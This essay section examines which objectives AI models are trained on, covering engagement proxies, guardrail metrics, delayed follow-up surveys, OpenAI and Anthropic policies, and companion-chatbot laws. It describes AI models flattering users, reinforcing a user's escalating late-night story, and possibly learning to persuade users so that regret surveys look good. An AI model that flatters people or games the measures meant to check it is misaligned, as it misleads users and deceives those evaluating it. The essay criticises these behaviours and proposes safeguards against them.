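A *guardrail metric* is an outcome that a product change must not worsen, even if it improves the main target. Suppose r is zero and a perfect guardrail removes every version with below-average benefit. The version the team then picks by the proxy will be 0.80 standard deviations better than average. All of that gain comes from the guardrail, because picking by the proxy is no better than picking at random from the remaining versions.

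Real guardrails are much weaker. If a company rejects a version only when a survey detects significant harm, almost every version will pass when the survey is small. It is safer to make the team show that any harm is below a stated limit. For a limit of 0.05 standard deviations, that takes about 6,400 survey answers per group when the true effect is zero. Even then, if ten releases each cause just under the permitted harm, the total could reach nearly half a standard deviation. A company can detect this cumulative harm by keeping a random group of users on an old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else.

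A company can learn from a proxy, such as the number of messages people send, by monitoring it without rewarding anyone for raising it. If people suddenly send twice as many messages about their medicines, the assistant's answers may have become confusing. But a number that every manager sees tends to become a goal.

A company that forbids optimizing for a proxy also has to block indirect ways of optimizing for it. A rule against training on retention would achieve little if it allowed training on a signal that predicts retention, as hearts did for Meta's assistant.

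The next table applies these options to particular uses. Its entries are judgments based on limited evidence, since nobody has measured r for most of these uses.

| Use | Proxy | Treatment | Better evidence of benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | Repeated listening over weeks | Add guardrails | Whether listeners are glad they found it |
| Writing code | Ratings of answers | Add guardrails | Whether the code works and still works a month later |
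| News | Time spent reading | Monitor | Accuracy, and what readers know |
| Learning | Minutes and messages | Monitor | A later test without help |
| Health advice | Messages and repeat visits | Monitor | Whether people choose suitable care |
| Personal advice | Thumbs-up ratings | Forbid | Regret weeks later, and whether the advice was accurate |
| Companionship | Time spent, especially after a goodbye | Forbid | Loneliness and human contact over months |

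Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much of this table should count as safe. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarizing, coding and finding information. They object to it for emotional support and life guidance, where a reply can affect someone's beliefs and decisions after the conversation ends.

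In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) also worry about work tasks. They use *alignment myopia* to mean training an assistant on people's immediate preferences without enough attention to later consequences. One of their examples is a year-long study in which AI made cancer specialists more productive early on, but the specialists also gradually lost expertise.

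Both positions have merit, because the right objective depends on the person's purpose as well as the task. Someone who needs a working script by noon can tell by then whether it works. A trainee who asks for the same script may be just as pleased with it but learn nothing, so a high rating from the trainee is weaker evidence of benefit.

Some of the research that Denton and colleagues review is weaker than their summary suggests. They cite the trial by Fang and colleagues as support for the claim that sustained use can contribute to loneliness, but that trial could not test the claim. The case against optimizing for approval depends only on approval being a poor guide to benefit, which the experiments on sycophancy support more directly.

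### Training on later outcomes

A company that stops using a proxy needs a better objective. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available, optional mode that is trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would pick the assistant's role: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them.

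Their example is someone who keeps asking whether ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, the reassurance can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though each reply would earn a good rating. The company would learn this only by looking at the whole series of conversations.

*Delayed follow-ups* are the simplest remedy. Days or weeks after a conversation, the company asks people who agreed to take part whether they regret what they did or have made progress toward their goal. Anderson and colleagues would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only after researchers have shown that the answers are valid.

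Follow-ups get fewer answers than ordinary ratings, but still enough to be useful. Suppose a company sends a follow-up after 1% of a million advice conversations and one in five people replies. That gives 2,000 answers, or 1,000 for each of two versions of the assistant, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. A follow-up of that size could detect an update that made the assistant seriously flattering, but couldn't guide small adjustments to its tone.

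A follow-up question can also ask for a *considered rating*, a judgment people make after they know what happened. The question should name the decision and its result, because "Was this conversation helpful?" prompts people to recall how they felt at the time. Objective outcomes, such as a score on an unaided test, are the best protection against answers from an assistant that leave someone satisfied but wrong.

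Training on such results is difficult because one outcome may depend on dozens of replies. Anderson and colleagues describe three approaches, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the person to consider another point of view.
- Train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
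- Collect later outcomes for whole conversations and prefer those that ended in less regret or more clarity.

Predictions of a later outcome can provide a reward after every reply without favoring long conversations. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that someone will later be glad of the conversation, then 50% after one reply and 70% after the next. If the reward for each reply is the change in that estimate, the two rewards are 0.1 and 0.2. The rewards always add up to the total change, so adding messages doesn't in itself increase the total reward. But someone still has to choose which outcome to predict, and a model that predicts it badly will reward the wrong replies.

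Denton and colleagues point out that diaries and repeated surveys, which researchers already use to follow people over time, are hard to use on a large scale. It is also difficult to trace a change to one feature of a model, because so much else happens in people's lives, and the results tend to arrive after a company has built the model. Better measures will therefore probably be more useful at first for deciding whether to release a version than for training it.

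### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they optimize

The two companies have published statements that fit much of this principle. In a 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI rejected time spent as a target. But the new priorities included user satisfaction, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, and sycophantic answers can raise satisfaction.

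OpenAI's fullest public statement is its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a section called "No other objectives" commits the company to optimizing responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because this rules out only "non-beneficial" time, OpenAI could still optimize for time that it considers beneficial. Outsiders can't judge whether it keeps the commitment without knowing how it measures benefit.

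The commitment also concerns responses, and OpenAI says the Spec covers the model rather than the entire product. A company could follow the commitment in training and still judge its staff by how often people return. The 2025 memo that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported set such a goal, a target for daily active users. If staff choose between versions with that goal in mind, the selection formula applies even if no training reward is based on return visits. The memo doesn't show what OpenAI's targets are now.

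In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and gives the example of an angry email that the sender might later regret.

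The example closely resembles the drafted messages that some Claude users wished they hadn't sent. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it. This happened with the flattering update of April 2025.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, says that people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, they need a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other sources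 of support.

This standard is close to considered approval, but the constitution is not a metric. A company can sincerely hold to it and still train its model toward something else by choosing a bad reward. Anthropic concedes in the preface that Claude's behavior might not always match the document.

Both companies have also added features that help people limit their use. OpenAI shows break reminders during long sessions. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a page where people can review up to a year of activity, set quiet hours and schedule break reminders, which they can dismiss. The page also includes questions such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster.

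Such features give the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a chance to act. Anderson and colleagues doubt that product design is enough if training still rewards immediate approval, because the behavior the assistant learns will work against these features. For example, a reminder after an hour of use can't undo the effect of flattery the user has already received.

### What the law covers

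Laws on companion chatbots mostly require warnings and emergency plans, and contain little about what a company may optimize. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

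An earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to adults as well. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues.

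A reminder every three hours affects only very long conversations. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes of use a day, so a company could double typical use without having to show a reminder.

Laws on addictive design come closer to regulating the objective. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict feeds that use information about a child to choose what to show, unless a parent consents. But they apply to feeds of material that users create or share, so they don't appear to cover a chatbot's replies.

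The European Union's AI Act applies to AI more generally. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that makes people feel guilty for leaving might count as manipulative, but it would be hard to show that ten more minutes of conversation did significant harm. None of these laws prohibits companies from using conversation length as a training reward.

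### Is it paternalistic?

People who enjoy long or flattering conversations may resent a company that decides these are bad for them. Anderson and colleagues would address this concern by letting people select the mode themselves. The assistant would give a short reason whenever it disagreed, and people could overrule it or switch back. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because the way a company labels its options still steers people.

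An optional mode also leaves the old objective in place for people who don't choose it. If a tenth of the people in the harmful domain chose a mode that did them no harm, the average loss there would shrink only from 0.56 to 0.50. Those who most enjoy reassurance may be the least likely to switch.

Refusing to optimize for a poor proxy is less paternalistic than optimizing for well-being. If a company stops rewarding its assistant for long conversations, it stops pushing people to have them, but anyone can still talk to the assistant for three hours. But a company that trains its assistant to improve people's lives has to decide what a better life is. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they want developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values.

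A similar danger arises when an assistant privately decides what an individual "really" wants. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that this undermines people's agency. The assistant may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

Anderson and colleagues observe that users have complained when an assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. A company can respond by offering different tones while keeping the same standard of accuracy. For example, an assistant can encourage someone who wants reassurance before an exam without telling them that a wrong proof is right.

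### Can an assistant game a survey?

A survey is also a proxy of benefit, and training on it can make it less reliable, as happened with hearts. An assistant rewarded for low regret might learn to persuade people that a bad decision was a good one. Surveying them later would not necessarily expose the problem, because they might still be persuaded, like the Claude users who still held false beliefs.

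This is a good reason to keep some measures out of training. A company could, for example, train partly on follow-up answers about regret, then have independent experts check whether the advice is accurate. If regret and accuracy both fall, the assistant has probably learned to influence the survey. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to repeat the same evaluations after major updates, which would help show when a measure stops working.

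A flawed survey may still be better than a proxy that is negatively correlated with benefit. If the survey's correlation with benefit is 0.3, using it to choose the best of 20 versions raises benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. Using a proxy with a correlation of −0.3 lowers benefit by the same amount. But optimizing too hard for the survey can make its correlation with benefit disappear, so the company should stop before then.

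### Will companies give up profitable engagement?

Anderson and colleagues argue that retention goals and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction, even when people would be better off with less. A flat subscription gives a company some reason to keep answers short, since it pays for the computing power each extra message uses. But the company still loses income when someone solves their problem and cancels.

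Even a feature meant to limit use can serve a company's interest in keeping users. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports TechCrunch's argument that Anthropic's reflection page subtly promotes AI, because a list of everything Claude has done makes it seem indispensable. The page also suggests ways of working that make it harder to switch to a rival. The Next Web concludes that the feature can be a genuine attempt to make use more deliberate and also keep people using Claude. A trial could test this by offering the page to a random group of users and measuring both whether they feel more in control of their use and whether they keep their subscriptions.

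Retention is an especially tempting compromise because it looks like a long-term measure. Denton and colleagues describe how designers of recommender systems moved from optimizing clicks to optimizing "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the system. They warn that designers of AI assistants could do the same.

Commercial pressure is therefore a reason for outside checks rather than an objection to the principle. Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies disclose the objective they optimize each mode for, so that auditors can compare the assistant's behavior with it. For this to work, companies should also disclose how they choose between versions of the assistant and what they reward their staff for.

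### Does measuring well-being invade privacy?

To find out whether advice helped, a company may have to ask about someone's marriage, health or loneliness. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) points out that AI chatbots already hold more intimate data than social media because people use them as a work tool, a confidant and a coach. A permanent well-being score for each user would add to the privacy risk, and a company could use it to find users who are easy to retain.

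Few of the methods here need such a score. A company can evaluate a version by asking a small random sample of volunteers one or two questions, then delete whatever links the data to each person once it has the group averages. Anderson and colleagues likewise recommend collecting minimal data that people choose to provide. They argue that companies now optimize for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives over time, and that no one audits the result.

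Privacy still limits what a company can learn. Anthropic leaves conversations connected to health tools out of its reflection page and doesn't use the page's information for any other purpose. These protections are sensible, but they remove some of the evidence about health, where time spent is the weakest indicator of benefit. People who volunteer to answer questions may also differ from those who refuse, and those in the most distress may not answer at all.

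As one way to let outsiders study sensitive data, Anthropic has tried having three external institutions design and run their own studies of Claude use through a privacy-preserving tool. Usage data alone won't show what happened after a conversation, so someone still has to ask the user.

### What if the conversation changes domain?

Someone may begin with algebra homework, say they are going to fail, and then write that they haven't slept for days. A company that assigns each conversation to a single domain would apply the homework objective to all of it. Anderson and colleagues cite a report of a man whose speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. As his sleep and eating suffered, the assistant kept reinforcing his sense of progress and urgency.

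The company could instead classify each message as it arrives, but it would often be unsure. With the earlier figures, optimizing for the proxy has a positive expected gain unless the chance that the conversation has moved into the harmful domain exceeds two-thirds:

chance × 0.56 > (1 − chance) × 1.12

That threshold is far too high for someone in distress. If the company weights harm in that domain ten times as heavily, the threshold falls to one in six. The decision depends on r and on how bad a mistake would be, so the same proxy validity may be acceptable in a conversation about recipes but not in one about suicide.

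Ratings from conversations that cover several topics need similar care. A student who presses thumbs-up after solving an equation may be rating the help with algebra and not the assistant's earlier reply about their family. If training applies that rating to every message, it will also reward whatever the assistant said about the family. The company can apply the rating only to the messages about algebra, or leave the conversation out of training.

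Anderson and colleagues suggest that during the conversation, the assistant watch for signs such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It can then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the person wants a different kind of help. The student might want to finish the algebra first, or need to stop and call someone.
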